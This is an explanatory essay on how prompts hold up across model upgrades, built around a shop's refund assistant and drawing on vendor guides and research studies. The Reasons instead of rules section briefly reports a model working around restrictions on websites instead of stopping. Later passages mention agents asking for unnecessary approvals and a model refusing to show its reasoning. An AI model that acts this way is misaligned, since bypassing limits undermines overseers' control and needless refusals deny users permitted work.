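### When instructions conflict

Sometimes the missing detail is elsewhere in the model's input. Suppose the system prompt still has the original line, but the refund assistant also retrieves the shop's help page, which gives customers 30 days from delivery.

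OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, with the developer's above the user's, and tells the model to treat retrieved text as information. On a strict reading, the model should therefore follow the system prompt and refuse the refund. But the help page is also good evidence of what the system prompt means. A model that uses the page to interpret the prompt finds no conflict and grants the refund. The ranking settles which instruction to follow only if the model has already interpreted the two as conflicting.

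Both decisions can go wrong. Kariyappa and Suh found that the causes of failure varied widely between models and tasks, so a developer can't assume that a model that handles one kind of conflict well will also handle another well.

Besides the system prompt and the user's request, coding agents read skill files and often a file called AGENTS.md, which holds standing instructions for agents working on a project. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to such files than earlier models were, and "strongly" recommends auditing them. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill file may cause the model to pause early. For example, a programmer might have added "confirm before changing the database" to a skill file during one delicate project and then forgotten about it. A model less sensitive to the file would carry on, while a more sensitive one would stop and ask. A user who had never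 opened the file might then think the assistant had simply become timid.

OpenAI suggests adding a sentence that puts the user's instructions above those in a skill. This suits a programmer working alone. In the refund assistant, however, the user is the customer, and letting customers override the shop's policies would cost the shop a lot of money. Each application therefore needs its own ranking of instructions. OpenAI also suggests having the model name the file that made it pause, quote the line, and separate what the file explicitly requires from the model's interpretation. If this works, the developer can tell a specification error from an interpretation error.

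### Reasons instead of rules

A developer can try to improve how a model handles gaps in its instructions by teaching it the reasons for them. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, a document it uses in training to describe how its general-access models should behave. An earlier version listed standalone principles, while the new one mostly explains the reasons for them and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic argues that rules don't cover every situation and can lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly where they don't serve their goal.

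One example in the constitution closely resembles the late parcel. A developer uses the system prompt to tell Claude to respond only in formal English, and a user writes in French. The developer may have wanted formality and forgotten about French speakers, or may have wanted English no matter what. Anthropic wants Claude to look for clues in the prompt. If Claude finds none, it might reply formally in both languages. This satisfies both possible intentions, but it wouldn't work for the refund assistant, which can't both pay and refuse.

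Developers can give reasons too. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 tends to perform better when it knows the intent behind a request. The refund line could read "Refund orders under 30 days old, so that customers have time to try the product." That gives a capable model grounds to count the 30 days from delivery, but also to refund someone who was abroad for two months and opened the parcel yesterday, which the shop may not want. Giving a reason extends an instruction to cases the developer didn't consider, including some the developer would have excluded.

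Critics can fairly object that inferred purposes are hard to check. A few lines of code can list every refund on an order more than 30 days old, but somebody has to read the conversations to judge whether each refund served the policy's purpose, and two reviewers may disagree. Customers could also learn which stories get them a refund. Anthropic accepts much of this in its constitution, where it writes that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify, and make a model harder to manipulate.

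Reasoning from a goal is riskier when a model is given restrictions, because it may treat them as obstacles. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that in most cases where Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This does not show that training on reasons caused the behavior, since a model trained only to finish its tasks might do the same.

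Both companies combine the two approaches. Anthropic keeps its firm rules for cases where a mistake would be severe. OpenAI advises developers using GPT-5.5 to save words like "always" and "never" for requirements that have no exceptions, and to give the model criteria for decisions that call for judgement. The shop could do the same by letting the assistant decide when the 30 days begin, while a separate program blocks any refund above a fixed amount.

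## Do old prompts work on new models?

Developers often rewrite a prompt when they move to a new model. If a shop does this and its refund assistant then handles more cases correctly, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the new model's effect from the new prompt's. It also doesn't show how well the old prompt would have worked on the new model.

### Testing the model and the prompt separately

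A crossed comparison solves this by running both prompts on both models. Let Q(model, prompt) be the percentage of test cases that a combination handles correctly. The total gain, Q(new, new) − Q(old, old), is then the sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{Q(\text{new},\text{old}) - Q(\text{old},\text{old})}_{\text{model part}} \; + \; \underbrace{Q(\text{new},\text{new}) - Q(\text{new},\text{old})}_{\text{prompt part}}.$$

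Suppose the refund assistant scores 70 with the old model and old prompt, 76 with the new model and old prompt, and 82 with the new model and a new prompt. Changing the model added 6 points, and changing the prompt added another 6.

Suppose the middle score is 68. The total gain is still 12 points, but changing the model loses 2 and changing the prompt adds 14. A developer who changed only the model would see a decline and might switch back, even though the new model does much better with a suitable prompt. If the developer changed both at once, they would see only the gain and not learn that the old prompt suited the new model poorly.

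The fourth combination is the new prompt on the old model. If the middle score is 76, the fourth score could mean several things:

| New prompt on the old model | What it means |
|---|---|
| 76 | The new prompt adds 6 points on either model, so the developer could have had that gain without upgrading |
| 70 | The new prompt helps only the new model |
| 60 | The new prompt leaves out something the old model needed, so a developer who switches back must restore the old prompt too |

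The fourth score also shows whether the split depends on which change comes first. The formula above changes the model first. If the developer instead changes the prompt first and the fourth score is 70, the prompt gets credit for none of the 12 points and the model gets credit for all of them. Neither split is uniquely correct, because six of those points require both changes. The two orders give the same split only if the fourth score is 76.

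### An experiment with image generators

The largest experiment of this kind, reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026), used image generators. Across two tasks, a total of 3,750 participants wrote nearly 37,000 prompts. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analyses for both tasks. They randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 secretly rewrote the prompts. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus.

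The first task, in December 2023, was to reproduce a target image as closely as possible. A neural network measured the similarity between each result and the target. The second task, in mid-2025, was to design a logo from a short brief, such as one for a Vermont brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. GPT-4.1 nano judged nearly 21 million pairs of logos, and the researchers turned its choices into ratings.

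The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 and the DALL-E 3 users' prompts on DALL-E 2, which gave them results for all four combinations of prompt group and model.

| | Copying an image | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain with DALL-E 3 | 0.19 standard deviations | 0.57 standard deviations |
| Model part | 51% | 93% |
| Prompt part | 48% | 7%, not clearly different from zero |
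| New prompts on the old model | No detectable gain | No detectable gain |

In the copying task, about half of the gain required both the new model and prompts written for it. People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and the extra words were as descriptive as the rest. These longer prompts did not improve DALL-E 2's results. The prompts therefore get credit for about half of the gain if the model is changed first, but for almost none of it if the prompts are changed first.

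The prompt part also differed less between the two tasks than its percentage share did. In standard deviations, the prompt part was about 0.09 for copying and 0.04 for logos, while the model part was about 0.10 for copying and 0.53 for logos. The prompt's share was only 7% for logos mainly because DALL-E 3 was much better at them. This comparison is rough because the two tasks used different scales.

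Jahani and colleagues also describe the choice of effort mathematically. The quality of the result is

$$Q = 1 - e^{-\theta s x},$$

where θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort put into the prompt. If each unit of effort costs k, the best amount is ln(θs/k)/(θs). With s = 1 and k = 0.01, doubling θ from 0.5 to 1 cuts the best effort from 7.8 to 4.6. When effort is cheap, as the researchers assume, this formula therefore implies that people should work less on their prompts as models improve, much as the shrinking-errors view predicts. The participants wrote longer prompts instead. One likely reason is that DALL-E 3 could use details that DALL-E 2 ignored, which the formula doesn't allow for.

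The experiment covers one upgrade of one kind of generator, and neither model retained earlier prompts. The logo ratings are a language model's subjective judgments, which the researchers could not check properly because human raters often disagreed with each other. The refund assistant is more like the copying task, since each case has a right answer. But its developer starts with a prompt tuned to the old model, while the participants started from scratch, so the developer has more to lose. The old prompts did better on the new model in both tasks, but this doesn't always happen with language models.

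### When the model changes under the same name

A prompt can stop working even if the developer changes nothing, because vendors sometimes update a model without renaming it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One prompt asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step. In the paper's first release, GPT-4's accuracy on this test fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June (reported in Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

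Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" while the June version almost always answered "composite". The model's usual answer had changed, but this was no evidence that it had lost an ability. They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt).

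Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to their test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, so the March version of GPT-4 had some ability on this set. Narayanan and Kapoor found no such ability, probably because they excluded composites with small factors, which are easy to identify.

The change in how GPT-4 responded to the prompt matters more to developers. In March, the step-by-step instruction raised its accuracy by 24.4 points. In June, the instruction made almost no difference, because the model skipped the steps and answered only yes or no. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this and agreed that such changes can break a product even if the model is as capable as before.

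*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, July 2026) describes answers to the same prompt changing within weeks. The paper tested models on rules with nested exceptions. In one example, an insurance policy covers a certain kind of damage on projects worth £100 million or more, unless the design was at fault, but projects worth £500 million or more are covered even then. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected a claim for a design fault on a project worth exactly £500 million. In April, with the same prompt and model name, it accepted the claim.

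| Model and rules | Correct in March | Correct in April |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, construction insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 (16 cases were new) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft crew certification | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft crew certification | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |

Claude Sonnet's two extra failures could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus's improvement probably isn't, because in March it had failed each of the same seven cases ten times out of ten. Still, the cause could be a testing error rather than a change in the model. An error in the researchers' testing program had earlier reduced GPT-5.3's score on another set from 64% to 27%, and they withdrew a finding about GPT-5.4 that they could not reproduce. They also work for a company that sells a rule engine whose main advantage is that its answers don't change, so evidence that language models are unstable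 would help their employer.

Most of the changes they found were improvements, but an improvement can still cause problems if the developer has built a workaround for the old error. Developers also can't always stay on an old model. By April, OpenAI had retired the name GPT-5.3, so anyone with a prompt written for it had to move to another model.

### What an upgrade breaks

Upgrades between named versions are easier to study because researchers can run both versions side by side. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) ran the same two prompts on 23 versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. Both prompts are used to grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. The UMBRELA prompt describes the criteria and asks the model for a grade. The EXAM prompt asks the model to rate how well the passage answers each of several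 questions, and the grade is calculated from those ratings.

The table shows how often the grade exactly matched a human's on one of the two sets of queries.

| Upgrade | UMBRELA prompt | EXAM prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 42.7% to 46.7% | 44.8% to 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 45.1% to 54.1% | 44.6% to 52.7% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
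| GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.4 nano | 39.4% to 51.1% | 47.8% to 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen3 8B | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |
| Qwen3 8B to Qwen3.5 9B | 42.8% to 36.1% | 15.2% to 56.4% |

Most of these upgrades helped, but some hurt performance badly. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini lowered the UMBRELA prompt's score by 20 points and raised the EXAM prompt's by six, so a developer could not have predicted the effect on one prompt by testing the other.

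On the second set of queries, GPT-5 mini's exact matches with the human grades under UMBRELA fell from 60.3% to 38.7%, but the correlation between its grades and the human ones barely changed, from 0.550 to 0.544. This suggests that it ranked the passages by relevance about as well as before but used different thresholds between grades. In the signal detection terms used by Dong, Hu and colleagues, its criterion had shifted more than its sensitivity. A clearer description of each grade might recover much of the loss, though the researchers did not test this.

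Yu and colleagues also counted regressions in individual grades, and found them in 28.0% of cases under UMBRELA when GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini. They describe this as a share of the old model's correct grades, but the average scores are only possible if it is a share of all cases. GPT-4o mini was right in fewer than 61% of cases, so nearly half of its correct grades became wrong after the upgrade.

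Some cases regressed even when the average rose. From Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite, exact matches under UMBRELA increased on both sets of queries, yet 5.7% of cases went from right to wrong. Fewer cases (2.3%) regressed in the smaller update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. The researchers repeated the Gemini runs three times and found stable averages, but they don't say how often individual grades changed between repeats, so some of these regressions may be due to chance.

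The specification view predicts that a more complete prompt works better after an upgrade, but the evidence is mixed. EXAM, which gives the model much more structure, limited regressions in the troublesome GPT upgrade to 11.5%. But from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, regressions were also 11.5% under EXAM and only 4.8% under UMBRELA. Extra structure can settle how to interpret the task, but each extra step is another place where the new model may behave differently.

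To find the causes of the regressions, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the written reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash versions. Under UMBRELA, it attributed 31% of regressions to the newer version giving too much weight to one detail and 14% to reading the criteria too strictly. Under EXAM, it attributed a third to the newer version grading slightly relevant passages as completely irrelevant, and another 18% to it reasoning correctly but then giving a grade that contradicted its reasoning. These figures are approximate, since the model was partly explaining its own mistakes and the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand.

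Small open models show the same pattern on other tasks. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies five updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. The older models solved 43 to 125 of the programming problems in HumanEval, and the newer ones failed 10 to 17 of those. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one older model correctly answered the blue whale, but its newer version answered the howler monkey.

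Regressions would matter less if developers could predict which cases were at risk. On multiple-choice questions, Sheng and Lu found that an answer was more likely to go wrong if the old model had been unsure of it. On programming problems, the old model's confidence predicted this much less well. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of three cases they describe, by 1.8 points. The gains were limited because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right.

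These two studies cover small or inexpensive models, and nobody has published a comparable test of the current flagships. Human relevance grades are also partly subjective, so some of the regressions in the first study may be reasonable disagreements. Still, both studies show that a new model can score higher on average and fail some cases that used to work. The risk is probably greater for prompts that leave requirements unstated, since Yang and colleagues found that changing models hurt performance on those requirements most.

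Prompts that software has tuned for one model also give mixed results on others. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), moving such a prompt to a different model helped in 31 of 49 combinations, hurt in 16 and made no difference in two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found mostly neutral or harmful effects in a test of logical inference, with an average loss of 1.4%. But in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), prompts whose examples had been cut down for one model usually worked on others, although one prompt cut down for a Qwen model didn't work on any of the other five. These studies moved prompts between different models, not only from an old version to its successor.

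### What prompting techniques are still worth

Chain-of-thought prompting, the most famous prompting technique, tells the model to reason step by step before it answers. Researchers measure its value by subtracting a model's accuracy when it answers directly from its accuracy when it reasons first. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, show that this difference depends heavily on what counts as a direct answer.

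Most earlier studies asked models for only the final answer, but many models write out their reasoning anyway. Ariel and colleagues compared these requested answers with forced answers, for which they wrote the start of the model's answer and cut it off a few words later. They tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, on mathematics problems with its reasoning mode off. Its score with chain-of-thought prompting was 2.7 points higher than with requested answers and 16.0 points higher than with forced answers. The requested answers were long on 79% of the problems, even though the prompt had told the model not to show its working.

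The 16.0 points are roughly what this model gains from written reasoning, and the 2.7 points are what a developer gains by asking for it. Across 29 smaller open models, the gain from reasoning over forced answers rose by about 1.07 points for each extra point of accuracy on these problems, while the gain over requested answers rose by only 0.03. Stronger models therefore benefit more from reasoning, but hardly more from an instruction to reason, because they often do it unprompted. Users can no longer switch reasoning off in flagship models from three leading developers.

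An old prompting technique can also make a new model less accurate. Developers have long included a few solved examples in their prompts. When Ariel and colleagues added five examples that showed only the answers to school mathematics problems, the open models mostly stopped writing out their reasoning. The share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points. When the models had to answer immediately both with and without the examples, the examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points, so they were still informative.

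Simpson and colleagues found a more extreme case in a test that asked whether a contract clause was of a certain type. With a standard prompt containing solved examples, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" almost every time and scored 53.9%. Without the examples, it scored 92.9%. Two Claude models did not have this problem and scored above 96% with the same examples.

Their attempt to repair a prompt also made the results worse. Claude Opus 4.6 had been rejecting eligible spacecraft crew, so they told it to consider each exemption independently. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but wrongful approvals rose from zero to 20, and accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. They tried only one revision, but the result shows why a plausible correction needs testing on cases the model already gets right.

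In studies of earlier models, the value of a prompting technique depended on the model. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested five ways of asking for Python code. The benefit of structured prompts shrank or became negative from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Solved examples continued to help substantially from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, and the results for Mistral models were mixed. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 and, despite its title, concluded that prompting strategies have to change with the model.

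General prompting advice is unreliable even on a single model. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that being polite to a model or restricting the form of its answers sometimes improved the answers and sometimes made them worse. They concluded that it is hard to know in advance whether a technique will help with a particular question.

The evidence supports Cherny's view that memorised tricks lose value, but it doesn't show that skill in writing prompts is now worthless. Participants in the image experiment were members of the public, and those using DALL-E 3 learned within 25 minutes to write more detailed prompts. David Holtz, one of the researchers, said in MIT Sloan's *Study*, a news article about the copying task, that the best prompters were people who could express ideas clearly in everyday language. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that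 practice in stating requirements helped far more than conventional prompt training.

Software also has difficulty taking over this work without information about what the user wants. In the copying task, GPT-4's automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2, often by adding details that were not in the target image. In the logo task, where extra details could do less harm, rewriting made no clear difference.

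## How prompt writing and testing are changing

A developer who upgrades to a new model has to decide what to do with a prompt that suited the old one. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a prompting guide with nearly every release, and since 2025 their advice has moved towards shorter prompts, with some reversals. The guides rarely include measurements, so developers need a way to test the advice on their own applications.

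### The guides from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2

OpenAI's 2025 guide for GPT-5 included long blocks of instructions to copy. One described how the model should search for information, including when to stop (once about 70% of the top results point the same way). Another allowed "an absolute maximum of 2 tool calls" (uses of an outside program, such as a search engine). But the guide also described an instruction for earlier models that worked less well with GPT-5. Cursor, a code editor, had told those models to "Be THOROUGH when gathering information." GPT-5 was already thorough, so on small tasks this instruction often made it search repeatedly for things it knew. After Cursor softened the wording, the model made better decisions about when to search.

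The advice for GPT-5.5, which Willison (2026) linked to on 25 April, went much further. OpenAI told developers to begin with the smallest prompt that "preserves the product contract", meaning what the application must deliver, instead of carrying over every old instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* explains that old prompts often spell out each step because earlier models needed help staying on track, but that with GPT-5.5 those steps can add noise or lead to mechanical answers.

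Its sample prompt for customer service sets the goal of resolving the customer's issue end to end, then lists what counts as success. The model must base its decision on the policy and account data, finish any allowed action before replying, and ask for the smallest missing detail if it lacks evidence. This would suit the refund assistant, but only if the policy is right. The assistant would still refuse to refund the late parcel if the policy were "Refund orders under 30 days old".

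Anthropic gave similar advice for Claude Fable 5, saying that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for it and can make its work worse. Developers used to ask models to write out their reasoning in the reply, but Fable 5 may refuse such requests. A refused request can then go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI became more cautious about rewriting prompts. Its *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* recommends running the old prompt on the new model first, then editing it only to fix failures that tests reveal, because a large rewrite makes it impossible to tell what caused a regression. *Using GPT-5.6* still favours short prompts, but suggests shortening them by removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and repeating the same tests. This is probably the better method for a product that already works, while starting afresh makes more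 sense when nobody remembers why much of the prompt is there.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* is the clearest exception to the advice to rewrite prompts. It says that prompts for Fable 5 should perform well on Fable 5.1 without changes, but it still asks developers to delete lines such as "hold all findings for the final response", because Fable 5.1 already gives users fewer updates while it works. Anthropic's claim covers a small step between two closely related models, so it is compatible with GPT-5.5 needing prompts written from scratch.

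For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended the review beyond the prompt to every skill and instruction file the model can read. For GPT-6.2, it recommends a smaller review, mainly of lines in old prompts like "be concise", since the model is now concise by default. In its Claude Fable 5.2 guide, by contrast, Anthropic tells anyone moving from Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 to review instructions written for those models. Anthropic also warns that caution can build up in an agent's prompt, notes and rules until the agent asks for unnecessary approvals.

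Both companies now restrict when developers can safely edit a system prompt. Anthropic recommends changing it only in new conversations, because Fable 5.2 can reject a stored conversation whose earlier text has changed. GPT-6.2 discards its saved reasoning after such a change, which can lower the quality of its answers. A shop that corrects the refund instruction in its system prompt on Tuesday may therefore have some customers in conversations that use the old instruction for the rest of the week.

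The evidence for all this advice is limited. OpenAI reports that in a sample of internal tests of coding agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15%, used 41–66% fewer tokens and cost 33–67% less. It calls the ranges directional and doesn't say which instructions it removed. Anthropic reports that it cut most of Claude Code's prompt without measurable loss, but this evidence also comes from programming. Both vendors charge by the token, so they don't profit directly from shorter prompts, though they do profit when customers upgrade.

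### What developers drop, keep and add

| | Practice | Current advice |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Capitalised emphasis | Replace "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when..." |
| Drop | Step-by-step scripts | Describe the result, and list steps only if their order or completeness matters |
| Drop | Requests to think harder or show reasoning | Use the effort setting |
| Keep | Goals and facts | State what the model can't find out for itself |
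| Keep | Output format | Specify it, or enforce it with a setting |
| Keep | Examples | Keep those that express a requirement or fix a measured fault |
| Add | Success criteria and stop rules | Say what must be true before the model finishes, and when it should give up or ask |
| Add | Precedence rules | Say which instruction wins when two conflict |
| Add | Limits on action | Say what the model may do alone and what needs approval |
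| Add | Effort settings | Test several levels again after each upgrade |

Developers wrote instructions in capitals for emphasis because older models tended to overlook tools and skills. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, so the same emphasis can make them use a tool too often. Developers who haven't tested the instruction without capitals would probably attribute this overuse to the model.

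Advice about examples is less settled. Anthropic's general guide calls them one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. But Anthropic's July 2026 post on context engineering says that examples of how to use a tool now confine its newest models to a narrow range of approaches, and recommends making the tool's use obvious from its design. For instance, a to-do list tool that accepts only the statuses "pending", "in_progress" and "completed" needs no example to show how to use it. Both statements can be true if examples help with the form of an answer but hinder the search for one. The earlier finding that answer-only examples stopped models from reasoning through mathematics problems fits this explanation.

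Some prompting advice works for one model but not for a closely related one. According to Anthropic, asking Claude to check its work before finishing reliably catches errors on most models, but Opus 5 already checks its work, and the instruction makes it check too much. Some users had dismissed role descriptions, such as "You are a support agent for a shoe shop", as useless, but OpenAI's recommended structure for GPT-5.5 opens with one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*.

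The prompt text needed to meet the same requirement can depend on the model. For children's medicines, Anthropic asks developers whose users may have questions about doses to paste in a block of rules exactly as written, and it supplies several versions for different models. All of them make Claude take a child's dose from the product's label, but some forbid it in much more detail from stating any number it remembers or works out from the child's weight.

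For a model that can spend money, the most important of the growing practices is limiting its actions. Under OpenAI's sample policy for GPT-5.6, a model asked to explain or review something reports back without making changes. If asked to fix something, it can make local changes and run harmless tests. It needs confirmation before making purchases, taking destructive actions or changing outside systems. Under a similar policy, the refund assistant could answer questions about the refund policy freely, pay clear claims, and pass large ones to staff. OpenAI recommends stating each rule once, since repeating "ask first" can make the model seek approval for safe steps too.

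Precedence rules are harder to write than they look. OpenAI's GPT-5 guide includes a deliberately flawed prompt for an assistant that books medical appointments. One line forbids booking without the patient's recorded consent, and another tells the assistant to book urgent cases without contacting the patient. OpenAI's corrected version tells the assistant to book "after informing" the patient. But informing patients is different from getting their consent, so a model that interprets both lines closely could still treat them as conflicting.

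Effort settings have partly replaced phrases like "think carefully" in prompts. Their names are misleading because "medium" on one Claude model may involve more thinking than "medium" on the next. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 on low effort scored close to Fable 5.1 on higher levels. On low or medium, it was also more likely to stop before finishing a long task, so a developer who lowers the setting to save money may have to add a line to the prompt to prevent this.

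### How Anthropic rewrites its own prompts

Vendors face the same problem with their own products, and their changes are sometimes more informative than their advice. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the system prompts that Anthropic's chat application uses for Fable 5 and 5.1.

The rule on searching shrank from about 115 words to 17. The old version prescribed one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. The new one is "Use as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more." Breunig suggests that Claude may have followed the old numbers too literally, though extra training on searching could also have made them unnecessary.

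Another rule, which defines which financial details count as sensitive, grew from 14 words to 62. The new version adds that savings balances are sensitive but rent payments, budgets and savings goals are not. A third rule, on bullet points, changed in content. The old prompt discouraged bullets without giving a reason, and Breunig thinks this partly explains why Fable 5 wrote dense paragraphs that read like lists with the bullets removed. The new prompt allows bullets where they help and explains that formatting can feel too formal in a personal conversation.

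The first two rules differ because a capable model can judge how many searches a question needs, but no model can infer from capability alone whether Anthropic regards rent as sensitive. The refund policy is like the second rule in that a model can't infer it either.

Some additions have little to do with the model's ability. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a long new section on copyright, which appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Both writers noticed a new rule against the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". A later version of Breunig's post traces nine such rules through four releases of Claude Opus. Anthropic removed many of them, presumably because training had fixed the problem, but had to restore the one about "honestly".

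Breunig worked from a leaked copy of the prompt, which nobody outside Anthropic can fully confirm. Willison used the text that Anthropic publishes, which omits the sections for particular tools. The rule about "honestly" appears in both, which is some evidence that the leaked copy is accurate.

Anthropic also adapts prompt length to the model. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* describes the prompts that Claude Code sent to different models. With Claude Code's memory feature on, the prompt for Opus 4.8 fell from 2,686 words to 830, while the cheaper Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received 2,094 words, including rules such as "don't write comments". Developers who use the short prompt with a cheaper model would be departing from Anthropic's practice.

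### Letting software rewrite the prompt

Models can help rewrite prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5 guide describes users who showed the model an unsuccessful prompt, explained how it failed, and asked for the smallest edits that would fix it. Several used the revised prompts in live products. OpenAI now offers a skill that lets its Codex agent update an application for a new model, and Claude Code's /doctor command trims skills and instruction files.

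These tools propose edits, but someone still has to test whether the edits help. A prompt optimiser automates that step too. One of the best known is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name. It runs a prompt on a few examples and collects the outputs and written feedback on what went wrong. A language model uses these to draft a new prompt, which GEPA keeps if it scores better on those examples. GEPA builds on a pool of prompts that each do best on at least one case, rather than only on the prompt with the best average score. A prompt that handles late parcels well can therefore stay in the pool and be used for later drafts, even if it does badly elsewhere.

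GEPA raised the average score across four tasks by about 12 points for the small open model Qwen3 8B and about 14 points for the stronger GPT-4.1 mini. The stronger model therefore benefited at least as much, contrary to what the shrinking-errors view would suggest. But neither model was a flagship even in 2025, and the gains were smallest on IFBench, the task closest to pure instruction following. Much of the improvement on the other tasks probably came from adding task information that the original short prompt had left out.

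To improve the refund assistant's prompt, an optimiser needs test cases with correct outcomes. If the correct outcome in one case is a refund on day 31 for an order delivered on day 25, GEPA may well find the missing rule about delivery. The developer still has to think of slow parcels first, but can state the requirement as a test case instead of a sentence. The developer also needs to hold back some cases for testing, because an optimiser can overfit the prompt to the ones it uses.

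### Do instruction files help coding agents?

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues had several agents fix real software problems with and without AGENTS.md or similar instruction files. Files written by a language model slightly lowered the success rate, while files written by the projects' own developers raised it by about 4% on average. Both kinds of file raised costs by roughly a fifth.

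The agents mostly did what the files asked, which was part of the problem because they ran more tests and read more of the project than the task required. The generated files also tended to repeat information that the agents could find elsewhere. When the researchers removed a project's other documentation, the generated files became useful.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect on efficiency. With the files present, the median running time across 124 code changes fell by about 29% and the output by about 17%. The study focused on efficiency, so it provides less evidence about whether the changes were correct. Both results could hold if good files reduce the amount of exploring an agent does and bad ones increase it.

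Both fit Anthropic's current advice better than they fit the use of long files. Anthropic recommends describing the project briefly, using most of the space for surprises that the code doesn't reveal, and moving detailed procedures into separate files that the agent opens when needed.

### Testing an upgrade

Suppose the shop wants to move its refund assistant to a new model. The prompt now says "Refund orders delivered less than 30 days ago". The developer writes 12 cases, gives each one five wordings of the customer's message, and runs every wording five times, which makes 300 runs. Six of the cases might be:

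| Case | Correct outcome | What the code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived day 25, writes day 31 | Refund | One refund, for the right order and amount |
| Arrived day 10, writes day 39 | Refund | The same |
| Arrived day 10, writes day 40 | No refund | No payment |
| Arrived day 3, writes day 40, says it came last week | No refund | No payment |
| No delivery date on record | Ask staff | A message to staff and no payment |
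| Asks how refunds work | Explain the policy | No payment |

The code checks the shop's records after each conversation, so a polite reply that promises a refund without paying it counts as a failure. A person or a second model has to check the tone of the replies, but a small sample is enough. Writing the table is useful even before the first run, because the developer has to decide in the third case whether exactly 30 days is too late, and the fifth case reveals a situation that the prompt doesn't cover.

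OpenAI's upgrade guide suggests a sensible order for the runs:

1. The old model with the old prompt and settings.
2. The new model with the same prompt and the same effort.
3. The new model with effort one level lower.
4. The new model with the smallest edit that fixes a failure found so far.
5. Any new features, tested separately.

This covers three of the four parts of the crossed comparison. A developer who might have to switch back should also test the fourth, the edited prompt on the old model. Developers should also test changes to settings outside the prompt separately from prompt edits. In one test of retail support, OpenAI raised GPT-5's score from 73.9% to 78.2% by switching to an interface that let the model reuse its earlier reasoning. If the prompt had changed at the same time, developers might have attributed the improvement to the prompt.

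In Kelly and colleagues' test, lower effort reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency far more than its accuracy. At the third step, the developer should therefore also count the cases that pass every time, a measure similar to reliable@k.

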